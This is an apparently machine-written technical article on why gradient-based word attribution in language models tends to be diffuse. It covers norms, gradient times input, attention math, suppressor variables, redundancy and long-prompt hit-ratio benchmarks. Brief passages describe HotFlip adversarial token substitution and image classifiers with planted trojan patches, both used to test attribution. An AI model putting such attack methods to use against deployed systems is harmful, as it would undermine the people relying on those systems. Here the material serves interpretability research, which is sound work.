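# Diffuse attribution in language models: why ranking words by gradient seldom isolates a cause

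## What does a gradient measure for a word, compared with a pixel?

Gradient-based attribution techniques estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a neural network's output. For a language model, they score every word, or piece of a word, in the text. Someone who wants to know why the model produced a certain answer can then start with the highest-scoring words. Researchers developed these techniques for image classifiers, where the parts are pixels, and began applying them to text in 2014. On text, the attribution is often diffuse, meaning that the total is spread over so many words that no small set stands out, and the ranking gives little help in choosing which word to change. This is partly because the gradient for a word is a different kind of object from the gradient for a pixel.

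### Tokens, embeddings, logits and gradients

Text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Because a network computes with numbers, the model first looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. That row is a vector called the token's embedding. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes, each layer then adds to the vector at each position, drawing in information from earlier positions. A last linear map turns the final vector into a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A text classifier works in much the same way but has one logit per class, such as "positive review" or "negative review".

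The derivative of a logit with respect to one number in an embedding is the rate at which the logit changes when that number moves by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. The gradient is the list of all such derivatives, one for each number in the input. Backpropagation computes the whole list in a single backward pass, whatever the length of the text, and this efficiency is much of the method's appeal. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), a paper on token-level attribution, points out that the established gradient methods each explain only one number, such as a class logit or the log-likelihood of one token, and that the user has to pick that number beforehand.

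### The saliency map for images

Most later work builds on the image version of gradient attribution in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which ranks the pixels of a given image by their influence on the score of a given class. If the class score were a linear function of the image, S(I) = w·I + b, the size of each weight in w would measure how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. A small change to a pixel with a large derivative changes the score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object.

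Simonyan and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A grey pixel is one number and a colour pixel is three, so for colour images they kept the largest absolute derivative of the three. The result is a saliency map, an image the same size as the original in which brighter pixels have more influence. They then used the maps to draw boxes around objects and entered a localisation contest, where the right box was missing from their five guesses in 46.4% of cases. The winner's error was 29.9%, but the winner had trained on object locations. Simonyan and colleagues had used only the class labels, so the maps evidently carried information about where the object was.

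Gradients suit pixels well because one can dim a pixel gradually and still have a picture at every stage. The derivative therefore describes a change that somebody could make.

### The first saliency maps for text

Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, applied the technique of Simonyan and colleagues to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The vocabulary had 29,493 entries, and each embedding had only ten numbers. Backpropagation gives a derivative for each of those ten numbers, but a map of the review needs one value per word. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), from later that year, explains how to get that value. A word can be written as a column of 29,493 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 at the word's place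 in the vocabulary. Multiplying the embedding table by this column gives the word's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the entry that is 1 equals the dot product of the gradient at the word's position in the review with the word's own embedding. This is now usually called gradient times input.

Their evaluation worked on whole sentences. They scored each sentence by the same rule, kept at most the top fifth of every review, and gave those sentences to a separate, simpler classifier. The classifier reached 82.84% accuracy on these extracts, against 83.04% on the full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences. This is a good result for picking sentences, but it doesn't show whether the method can pick the right word inside a sentence, which is harder and is what matters for finding a cause.

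Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* that the basic units in language are word vectors, whereas in vision they are single pixels. In their sentiment experiments, they kept the derivatives separate, drawing one row per word with a cell for the absolute derivative of each of the 60 embedding numbers. For "I hate the movie", all three of their recurrent networks put high values in the row for "hate", and the one that reads in both directions had almost nothing elsewhere. Four rows of 60 cells fit on a page, but for a second experiment, with vectors of 1,000 numbers, they averaged the values into one cell per word. With a prompt of several hundred tokens, there is hardly any alternative to combining the values in some way.

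### Four ways to turn a vector into a score

Four rules are commonly used to reduce a word's gradient to a single number, and *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites work that uses each. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the derivatives. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which is the length of the gradient vector. The mean averages the derivatives, keeping their signs. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the matching number in the word's embedding and adds the products.

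Suppose token A has the embedding (1, 2, 0.5) and the gradient (2, −1, −2), and token B has the embedding (0.5, 1, 1) and the gradient (4, 0, 0).

| Rule | Calculation for token A | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 2 + 1 + 2 | 5 | 4 |
| L2 norm | √(4 + 1 + 4) | 3 | 4 |
| Mean | (2 − 1 − 2) / 3 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| Gradient times input | 2·1 + (−1)·2 + (−2)·0.5 | −1 | 2 |

Token A ranks first by the L1 norm and second by the other three rules, although the model and the gradients are the same. The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the logit can rise per unit of distance the embedding moves, in any direction. It is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the output from one that opposes it. The mean has a sign, but positive and negative derivatives cancel, so a token to which the logit is very sensitive can score near zero. Li and colleagues averaged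 absolute values, which gives the same order as the L1 norm for embeddings with the same number of dimensions. Gradient times input estimates how much higher the logit is with this embedding than with a vector of zeros in its place. For token A the estimate is −1, so the token appears to lower the logit.

Real models show the same disagreement. Bastings and colleagues give a sentence from a set of film reviews in which the token "eastwood" receives the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient times input. Integrated gradients, a variant that averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relies on actors' names would find evidence for or against this depending on the scoring method.

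The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* gives an example of what unsigned scores miss. A small sentiment model classifies the phrase "a sometimes tedious film" as negative. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" changes the prediction to positive with high confidence, and the signed scores shift substantially, but the L2 norms barely move. Signed scores can also mislead. On one sentence in the same tutorial, gradient times input gave the opposite result to every other method. Gradient times input is still in everyday use. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) includes it among the methods it compares and notes that researchers who study the internals of language models rediscovered it under the name "attribution patching".

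### What a bag-of-words model offers and an embedding does not

The intuition that a word has a single weight comes from an older kind of model. A bag-of-words classifier has one input for each vocabulary entry, set to 1 if the word occurs in the text and 0 if it does not, and its logit is a constant plus the weights of the words that occur. With the vocabulary of Denil and colleagues, a 200-word review would leave more than 29,000 inputs at zero, and those words contribute nothing. If "tedious" has the weight −1.4 for the positive class, deleting it raises the logit by 1.4, whatever else the review contains. For any word in the text, the gradient, the gradient times input and the word's contribution are the same number, because its input is 1. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) justify multiplying gradients by inputs on the general ground that, in a linear system, weight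 times input is what the input adds to the score.

Dense embeddings have none of these properties. The rows for "the" and "tedious" are both full of non-zero numbers, so no token gets a score of zero merely because of how the model represents it. The derivatives also depend on the rest of the text, so the value for "tedious" can differ from one review to the next. A vector of zeros doesn't represent an absent word. It is another point in the embedding space, usually one where no word lies, and gradient times input implicitly uses it as the point of comparison. Images have a milder form of this problem. Smilkov and colleagues observe that multiplying by the input gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, so if black is encoded as zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

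### From a small step to a different word

A text can be edited only by deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and these are discrete changes. No edit adds 0.01 to the fourth number of an embedding. Work on adversarial training, which makes a model more robust by shifting embeddings slightly in the most harmful direction, shows that such shifts usually don't correspond to a change of word. Perturbed embeddings typically match no entry in the dictionary, according to *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019). *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021) mapped perturbed embeddings back to words and found that, under adversarial perturbation, only about 20% came back as a different word, while the rest came back as the original.

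The gradient can nevertheless provide an estimate for a real replacement. If *g* is the gradient at some position, *a* the embedding of the present token and *b* that of a candidate, then

change in the logit ≈ g · (b − a).

For token A above, with g = (2, −1, −2), a replacement with the embedding (1.5, 0, 1) differs from the original by (0.5, −2, 0.5), and the estimate is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. Another replacement, (0, 2, 1), differs by (−1, 0, 0.5), and the estimate is −2 − 1 = −3. The gradient and its L2 norm of 3 are the same in both cases, but the first edit should raise the logit and the second should lower it by more. A single score per token cannot represent both estimates, because each depends on the replacement as well as the original word. Gradient times input covers only the formula's term for the present token.

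*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses this estimate to attack text classifiers, with the training loss in place of the logit in the formula above. Computing the exact effect of every single-token replacement in a 100-token text, with a vocabulary of 29,493, would take nearly three million runs of the model. The estimate takes one forward and one backward pass, plus some multiplication. On a classifier that reads individual characters, the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average and made the model misclassify most texts.

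Ebrahimi and colleagues found far fewer successful replacements for whole words than for characters. They required a replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original word, and they left function words alone. Under these conditions they could produce only 41 successful examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. Much of that scarcity is due to the conditions, which were meant to preserve the meaning; without them, turning "good" into "bad" would have counted as a success. But Ebrahimi and colleagues also attribute it partly to the geometry of the embedding space. A model that builds its vectors from characters can produce a vector for any string, so its space is more densely filled than that of a word-level model, which has only the vectors in its table.

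Whichever norm is used, the linear estimate is most reliable for short steps, and short steps seldom reach another word. A replacement that changes the meaning may be far from the original word, where the gradient at that word can be a poor guide. The L2 norm gives the slope in the steepest direction, whether or not any word lies in that direction. The estimated change for an actual replacement equals the norm times the distance only if the new word lies exactly along the gradient, and otherwise it is smaller. A high gradient norm is therefore a reason to try edits at that position, but measuring their effect still requires running the model.

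### Image gradients are noisy too

Raw gradient maps are hard to interpret for images too. Smilkov and colleagues describe them as typically noisy, with bright pixels that look randomly scattered and only roughly match the regions a person would pick. When they gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see, the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated sharply, although the classification stayed correct. To get a cleaner map, they averaged the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and saw little further improvement beyond 50 copies. They left open whether the scattered bright pixels are an error of the method or an accurate description of what the network does.

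Gradient maps of images can be tidied up afterwards because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) remarks that dark pixels between bright ones can hardly be unimportant, since they are probably part of the same shape, and a viewer fills them in without effort. Algorithms can fill them in too. In their localisation test, Simonyan and colleagues took only the top 5% of pixels as certain to belong to the object, then used a segmentation program to extend the region to pixels of similar colour. Grad-CAM, a popular later method, scores features that each summarise a region, so it produces a blurred patch from the start. In a sentence, "not" may stand beside "the", but that is no reason to give "the" part of the score for "not". Denil and colleagues scored whole sentences instead, but such scores don't show which word mattered.

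A tidy gradient map can also mislead. Bau recounts an experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the top layer of image classifiers so that the classifiers could no longer classify anything. The resulting gradient maps were still nearly indistinguishable from the originals.

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, put image attribution to a stricter test with a known answer. They trained two image classifiers to give a wrong label whenever a certain small patch appeared in the picture, a planted fault called a trojan. For each of 100 pictures with a patch, they knew exactly which pixels had caused the error. They ran 16 attribution methods from a standard software library and measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each method's map and the true position of the patch. As a baseline they used an edge detector,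 a filter that traces outlines without using the classifier.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. This method, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had used on image classifiers a decade earlier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. On average, plain gradient maps did modestly better than the edge detector, as did four other methods that alter the input. The score is strict, since a map that highlighted only the middle of the patch would correlate weakly but still be useful to an engineer. Casper and colleagues add that occlusion has known difficulties with very small features, very large ones and combinations. Even so, occlusion, which changes the input, outperformed the methods that rely on gradients on images, where gradients should work best.

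### Share, rank and faithfulness

One can measure how diffuse an attribution is by computing shares. The share of a token, or of a set of tokens, is its fraction of the total score. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) computes a token's share by dividing the L2 norm of its gradient by the sum of the norms over all tokens, which gives a value between 0 and 1. If A and B from the table made up the whole text, their shares would be 3/7 and 4/7. Signed scores need an extra step, usually taking absolute values, because positive and negative entries would otherwise cancel in the total.

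A token's rank is its place in the list of tokens sorted by score. Bastings and colleagues use it to measure how far down the list a reader must go, on average, to find every token known to matter. A token can rank first and still hold only a small share of the total score. In a text of 100 tokens, for example, the top token may hold 2% of the total and each of the others a little under 1%, which leaves 98% of the score spread across the other tokens.

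Neither number measures faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution matches what the model actually used rather than what looks reasonable to a person. In one of Li and colleagues' first examples, their simplest network correctly classed "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but its saliency map gave high values to the second clause and almost none to "I hate the movie". When they fed it the second clause alone, the network confidently classed it as positive, so the negative verdict on the full sentence must have come from the words with almost no saliency.

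## Why does nearly every token receive a score?

A token can receive a score because the output depends on it, or simply because the gradient of a language model is almost never exactly zero. Both usually apply within one text. An attribution spread over forty words is correct if the output depends on all of them, and a better method will not narrow it down. Spread that comes from the arithmetic of the method carries no information about the text, and another method might remove it.

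### The gradient in one attention head

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which combine information from different tokens through attention. The basic unit of attention is the head, which takes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token. A calculation with a single head is enough to show why scores of zero are rare.

The head multiplies the embedding eₜ of token t by two learned matrices. One product is the key, kₜ = Wₖeₜ, which determines how much weight the token gets. The other is the value, vₜ = Wᵥeₜ, which is what the token adds to the average. The head compares every key with a query vector q, which belongs to the position that collects the information. The weight of token t is

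αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σₛ exp(q·kₛ/√d),

where d is the number of entries in a key and the sum runs over all tokens. This is the softmax function again, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. A fixed vector w turns the average into a single output:

f = w·Σₜ αₜvₜ.

Suppose that q is fixed too, so that it doesn't depend on the words in the text. A small change in eₜ then affects f in two ways. It changes the token's value, which adds αₜWᵥᵀw to the gradient. It also changes the token's key and therefore all the weights, because they have to add up to 1. If the match q·kₜ/√d rises slightly, αₜ rises at the rate αₜ(1 − αₜ), and every other weight αₛ falls at the rate αₛαₜ. Multiplying each of these rates by w·vₛ and adding them up gives αₜ(w·vₜ − f). The match itself changes with the embedding at the rate Wₖᵀq/√d. Together,

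gradient for token t = αₜ [ Wᵥᵀw + (w·vₜ − f) Wₖᵀq/√d ].

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) proves the corresponding theorem for a text classifier with one layer of several attention heads. Its formula averages over the heads and is identical to this one when there is only one head.

The gradient is zero only if αₜ or the bracket is zero. The weight αₜ can't be zero, since an exponential is always positive, as *On Identifiability in Transformers* also notes. The bracket contains two vectors, Wᵥᵀw and Wₖᵀq/√d, which are the same for every token in the text. Only the number w·vₜ − f differs between tokens. The two vectors can cancel only if they lie on the same line and that number has exactly the right value. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two learned vectors practically never lie on the same line. The norm of each token's gradient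 is at least αₜ times the length of the part of Wᵥᵀw perpendicular to Wₖᵀq.

### What the head gives to an unimportant word

We can compare the formula with the effect of deleting a token. The deleted token's weight is redistributed among the others in proportion to their existing weights, and f changes by αₜ(f − w·vₜ)/(1 − αₜ). Suppose the text is "a dull film", the two fixed vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the head has the following invented weights and values. The output is f = 2/3 × (−3) = −2.

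| Token | Weight αₜ | w·vₜ | Gradient norm | Share of the total | Change in f if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/6 | 0 | 0.37 | 22% | −0.4 |
| dull | 2/3 | −3 | 0.94 | 56% | +2.0 |
| film | 1/6 | 0 | 0.37 | 22% | −0.4 |

"A" and "film" add nothing to the average, but they dilute the effect of "dull". Deleting either one raises the weight on "dull" from 67% to 80%, which lowers the output. Part of their score therefore reflects a real dependence, but together they receive 44% of the total gradient-norm score and account for only 29% of the deletion effects.

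If w·vₜ equals f, the token's contribution is exactly average for this text, and deleting it changes nothing. Its gradient is still αₜWᵥᵀw, so its whole score is an artefact. Lopardo and colleagues discuss this case of a "typical" value vector and point out that the gradient then depends only on the attention weight and the matrices.

Attention weights are a poor guide to importance. A head's weights must add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that when a text has more tokens than the head's value vectors have entries, many different sets of weights can produce the same output. In BERT, an early transformer for language, the middle layers put a lot of weight on the marker that separates two sentences. When the paper removed the component of the attention that has no effect on the head's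 output, the peak at this marker disappeared.

Methods that change the text can give an ordinary word a score near zero. LIME, for example, replaces random sets of words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Lopardo and colleagues show that, in their classifier, a word's LIME score is close to zero when its weighted value is close to the placeholder's, so the score depends on the choice of placeholder.

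Lopardo and colleagues' classifier is much simpler than a real language model. It has one layer, no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and no non-linear steps apart from the softmax. Its query comes from a special marker, whereas the query in a model that generates text depends on the words, which adds terms to the gradient. A generating model also blocks attention to later tokens, so their gradient is exactly zero, but it can still attend to every token before the predicted one. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the close relation between gradients and attention weights may not hold in deeper models. They also trained a six-layer classifier, but there they compared attention weights only with LIME scores. The single-head formula therefore explains why zeros are rare, but it doesn't predict how large the scores in a deep model will be.

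### How a norm builds a floor

The L1 and L2 norms combine the magnitudes of the derivatives and ignore their signs, so many tiny derivatives produce a substantial score. A non-zero score would do little harm if it were tiny.

In an invented example, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers. One token has no useful effect on the logit, but each of its derivatives is 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Its score, the L2 norm of those derivatives, is √(4,096 × 0.01²) = 0.64. A second token has the same noise and also a real effect of 0.5 in one direction, so its score is √(0.64² + 0.5²), or about 0.81. The real effect is fifty times as large as any single noise derivative, but it raises the score by only about a quarter.

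This happens because the embeddings have so many dimensions. With embeddings of ten numbers, like those in the film-review classifier of Denil and colleagues, the same noise would give a norm of 0.03, and the real effect would raise it to 0.50. The problem is worse with the L1 norm than with the L2 norm, which gives large derivatives more weight by squaring them. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the L1 norm is about 41.0 for the token without the effect and 41.5 for the token with it, a difference of 1%.

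If the second token is placed in a prompt of 500 tokens and the other 499 have only the noise, this important token holds 0.25% of the total L2 score, compared with 0.20% for an equal share. The attribution is almost flat, and the important token ranks first only because the noise is the same for every token, which is unlikely in a real model. In the formula for the attention head, for example, αₜ multiplies the whole gradient, so tokens with more attention have a higher floor. An unimportant token with noise of 0.013 per dimension would have a norm of 0.83 and outrank the important one.

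Gradient times input keeps the signs, so much of this noise can cancel. If the embeddings have length 1 and the noise derivatives have random signs, the noise typically adds up to about 0.01 instead of 0.64. If the embedding also points in the direction of the real effect, the effect adds 0.5 and stands out.

But the embedding may not point in that direction. If the two are at right angles, the real effect adds nothing to the score, although replacing the word with another could still change the logit by moving the embedding in that direction. An embedding unrelated to the effect would typically have a component of about 1/64 in that direction, which adds only 0.008 to the score, less than the noise.

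Real effects can also cancel within one token. With the gradient (2, −2) and the embedding (1, 1), gradient times input is zero, but by the linear estimate, replacing the embedding with (1.5, 0.5) would raise the logit by 2. A sharper ranking by gradient times input may therefore miss a strong effect that a flat ranking by norm includes but may not distinguish from noise.

### Mixing and noise in deep networks

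Every layer mixes information from other positions into each vector, so the later layers combine vectors that are already mixtures. *On Identifiability in Transformers* measured this in the 12-layer model BERT-Base by computing each input token's share of the contribution to every internal vector, using texts that averaged 58 tokens. The token at a vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other token had the largest share at 30% of the positions.

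These figures probably overstate the mixing, because they use gradient norms and so include the floor. Even if 57 other tokens each receive a small score for little reason, those scores add up to a large part of the total. A share of 10.7% is also about six times the 1.7% that an equal split would give. The paper also found that a simple linear map could identify the original token from the last layer's vector in 93% of cases. Information from many tokens clearly reaches every position, but a token's share of the gradient norm doesn't measure how much of the output depends on that token.

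Mixing makes an exact zero even less likely. Because each layer adds its result to the vector already at a position, information can pass through a layer or around it. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with two layers of one head each, which give four routes from input to output: around both heads, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. BERT-Base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so attention alone allows 13¹², or about 23 trillion, combinations of heads and bypasses. A token's gradient is the sum of the contributions along every route from that token to the output, so it is zero only if those contributions all vanish or cancel exactly.

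Depth adds another kind of noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradients change rapidly and almost independently from one input to the next, like white noise. The effect grows with depth and is one plausible source of the small random derivatives in the example above.

Shattered gradients correctly give the logit's response to a very small change in the input, but that response may reverse when the change is slightly larger, and replacing a word usually changes the input much more. Scattered gradients, which Smilkov and colleagues also saw in images, can therefore be accurate and still be useless for predicting the effect of an edit.

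### Inputs that cancel noise elsewhere

Some inputs contain no information on their own about what a model is meant to predict, but can still receive a high score because the model needs them to correct other inputs. Statisticians call these inputs suppressor variables. Their high scores are not due to noise in the gradient.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) revisits two simple examples that Haufe and colleagues introduced in 2014. In the simpler one, a model must predict Y from two inputs, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model adds the inputs, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. Both inputs have a weight of 1 and hence a gradient of 1, although X₂ alone would be useless for predicting Y.

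The suppressor can even get the larger weight. In Haufe and colleagues' other example, X₁ is Y plus noise, X₂ is noise alone, and the two noises are correlated. The ratio of X₂'s weight to X₁'s is −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With the variances they use for their plots, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 would give a ratio of about −1.01, so ranking the inputs by the size of their weights would put the uninformative one first.

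Function words could also receive scores. For example, a model might judge how negative a review is by counting negative words. Long reviews contain more of these regardless of tone, so the model should correct for length, which it could do by subtracting some amount for each "the". Every "the" would then affect the output without revealing anything about the reviewer's opinion.

Such a score is misleading only for some questions. In the example of Haufe and colleagues, a change in X₂ also changes X₁, and the model's output stays the same. Deleting "the" leaves the negative words in place and does change the output, so the gradient is accurate about the effect of that edit. But it would be wrong to conclude that "the" is evidence of a negative opinion, or that the model has learned a false association between the two.

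Haufe and colleagues argue that this problem affects most popular attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and methods based on Shapley values, which divide credit using a rule from game theory. The problem arises because these methods don't properly account for how inputs are related in the training data. The same two weights would mean something quite different if X₁ and X₂ were independent pieces of evidence. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that the methods can't distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a factor that influences both the input and the prediction target. A developer would often want to remove a model's reliance on a confounder but keep its use of a suppressor. These results come from small constructed examples, so they show that the problem can arise, but not how much of the spread in a long prompt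 comes from suppressors.

### Redundant cues and joint cues

A model may also depend on many words in a more ordinary sense. Let a and b represent two cues in a text, each equal to 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. Here both are present. The table compares three ways they might determine an output f.

| | Redundant cues: f = min(1, a + b) | Joint cues: f = ab | Separate contributions: f = (a + b)/2 |
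|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both cues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for each cue | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output if a falls to 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Output without a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Output without a and b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two cues are redundant, either one is enough to produce the output. Slightly weakening or deleting one cue therefore changes nothing, but deleting both removes the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a function with this behavior to show that both gradients and single deletions can miss important inputs. Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, because the gradient is zero and so the product is too.

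Repeated sentiment words are close to this case. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gave a small sentiment classifier the phrase "a bad movie", which it classed as negative with a confidence of 0.9981. Adding "terrible", "awful" and "horrible" raised the confidence to 0.9984. Probabilities can't rise much above that level, so the softmax alone could account for the small increase. But the three extra words also raised the gap between the two logits, which has no upper limit, only from about 6.3 to 6.4.

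An editor who removes one of the four adjectives would probably see almost no change and might decide that the word doesn't matter. Testing the other three the same way would lead to the same conclusion about each, even though the four together are almost certainly the reason for the classification.

A single cue can show a similar effect once the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034. Researchers call this saturation. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found it in an image classifier by gradually scaling pictures from black to full brightness. For most pictures, the output levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness, and the scores before the softmax levelled off too. The paper hypothesizes that the gradients of important features fade once a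 network has learned those features well. If so, the strongest evidence in a text may have some of the weakest gradients.

Saturation makes an attribution more diffuse because of the floor. Suppose it reduces the real effect in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.05. The token's norm falls from 0.81 to 0.642, while the norm of an unimportant token stays at 0.640, so the token barely stands out. Comparing the text with a neutral input is one way to address saturation.

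Joint cues behave in the opposite way. When f = ab, each cue matters only if the other is present, and deleting either removes the output. With both present, each correctly has a gradient of 1. But gradient times input also gives each cue a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 while f is only 1. If an output needs ten conditions at once, the product of ten cues gives each the same gradient and a tenth of the total score. This attribution is diffuse and correct, and it is useful because changing any one of the ten would change the output.

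In negation, one word contributes both on its own and jointly with another. Let g stand for "good" and n for "not", and let the sentiment be f = g − 2gn. "Good" alone gives 1, "not good" gives −1, and "not" alone gives 0. In "not good", the gradient is −1 for "good" and −2 for "not". Deleting "good" raises the output from −1 to 0, and deleting "not" raises it to 1, so both words should receive a score. "Good" counts against the review in this phrase, which may surprise a reader. *Explaining Explanations* found a comparable pattern in how its classifier handled "there's little to love", where the interactions between the words were negative.

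A concentrated attribution can be just as misleading as a diffuse one. Shrikumar and colleagues also discuss the function min(a, b), which resembles the joint cues because removing either input reduces the output to zero. Yet the gradient assigns the whole score to whichever input is smaller. If a is 1 and b is 0.9, the gradient is 0 for a and 1 for b, so b gets the whole score. If a then drops to 0.8, a gets it instead.

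Finally, an output can depend on many words that each contribute a little, as in the last column of the table. If a hundred words in a letter each make it slightly more formal, a classifier that recognises formal writing might depend on all of them. Each word's share would then be about 1%. Those scores are correct, but changing one word would barely affect the output, so an editor would have to rewrite much of the letter to change the classification.

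### Which part of the spread is information?

For someone who wants to change the output, a token's score is informative if editing that token, alone or together with others, would have an effect. By this standard, the floor that a norm produces from small derivatives is an artefact, and so is the score of a token whose value is exactly average for its head. The scores of joint cues and of many small contributions are informative. So are the scores of suppressors, if they are read as facts about the model rather than about the subject of the text. Scores that result from mixing are partly informative, because information from many tokens does reach the output, but a norm makes their contributions look more even than they are.

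The scores of redundant cues err in the other direction and are too low. No way of combining the derivatives can correct this, because two redundant cues and two irrelevant words can both have a gradient of exactly zero, and the L1 norm, the L2 norm, the mean and gradient times input are all zero when the gradient is zero. Distinguishing the cues from the irrelevant words requires a comparison with an input that lacks both cues.

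The number of possible deletion tests grows quickly with the number of tokens deleted together. A text of 100 tokens has 100 single deletions, 4,950 deletions of pairs and 161,700 of triples, and testing four adjectives that can substitute for one another would require deleting all four at once. The ranking contains only 100 scores, one per token, so even without noise it can't record which tokens can replace each other and which depend on each other. Averaging or a better backward pass may lower the noise floor, but it won't supply this information.

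## How widely are the scores spread in long prompts?

A noise floor is a bigger problem in a long prompt than in a short one, because a 4,000-token prompt may contain no more relevant words than a 400-token prompt.

### Measuring concentration

If one knows which tokens are relevant, their share of the total score shows how much of the attribution is in the right place. Usually nobody knows this, so researchers write test prompts with a planted answer. Entropy, a standard measure of how even a set of shares is, doesn't require a known answer. If pᵢ is the share of token i, the entropy is

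H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and exp(H) is the effective number of tokens. With n equal shares the effective number is n, and if one token holds the whole score it is 1.

In the earlier example "a dull film", the effective number is 2.7 for the gradient norm and 2.2 for the deletion effects, which are less evenly spread. The effective number is also sensitive to the many small scores in a long prompt. Suppose ten tokens in a prompt of 1,000 each have 5% of the total score and the other 990 share the remaining half equally. The effective number is 199, although a reader who looked only at the top ten would think the attribution fairly concentrated.

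The effective number doesn't depend on which tokens hold the score, so it would still be 199 if the top ten were all commas. If a single irrelevant comma held the whole score, the relevant tokens would have a share of zero, but the attribution would be as concentrated as possible. A low share for the relevant tokens can therefore mean either that the score is spread out or that it falls on irrelevant tokens.

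### A hidden message in irrelevant text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, measured the share of relevant tokens in prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They hid a short message, such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", in a long passage of unrelated text. They instructed the model in a system prompt at the start to answer briefly from the document, and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they used each attribution method to score every input token for its contribution to the answer token, "Yin".

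Zhang and colleagues call their measure the hit ratio. It is the share of the total score on the system prompt, the message and the query together, averaged over messages placed at different depths in the text. They compared gradient norm and gradient times input with four other existing methods:

- TokenSHAP runs the model on random subsets of the tokens and estimates Shapley values.
- Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD) translates the model's internal vectors into predicted tokens and follows how the prediction shifts.
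- AtMan changes the attention to individual tokens and records the effect on the output.
- AT2 learns from deletion experiments how much weight to give each attention head.

They also tested their own method, attention bias optimization (ABO), which searches for the changes in attention that make the answer most probable. The table gives hit ratios in percent for three models. "DeepSeek-14B" is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

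| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | Mistral-7B, 1,000 | 10,000 | DeepSeek-14B, 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.50 | 3.75 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 7.20 | 0.72 | 8.20 | 0.82 |
| Gradient norm | 11.49 | 8.21 | 4.44 | 2.28 | 10.22 | 1.17 | 9.35 | 1.43 |
| Gradient times input | 12.20 | 4.44 | 3.49 | 1.68 | 13.58 | 1.81 | 10.27 | 1.45 |
| TDD | 15.57 | 10.83 | 7.29 | 3.37 | 13.28 | 4.39 | 12.71 | 3.51 |
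| TokenSHAP | 17.73 | 14.82 | 9.91 | 5.24 | 15.54 | 3.73 | 16.73 | 3.81 |
| AtMan | 19.94 | 16.69 | 12.67 | 4.34 | 20.22 | 3.12 | 18.88 | 2.83 |
| AT2 | 21.15 | 18.27 | 12.28 | 6.62 | 20.43 | 5.59 | 21.76 | 4.99 |
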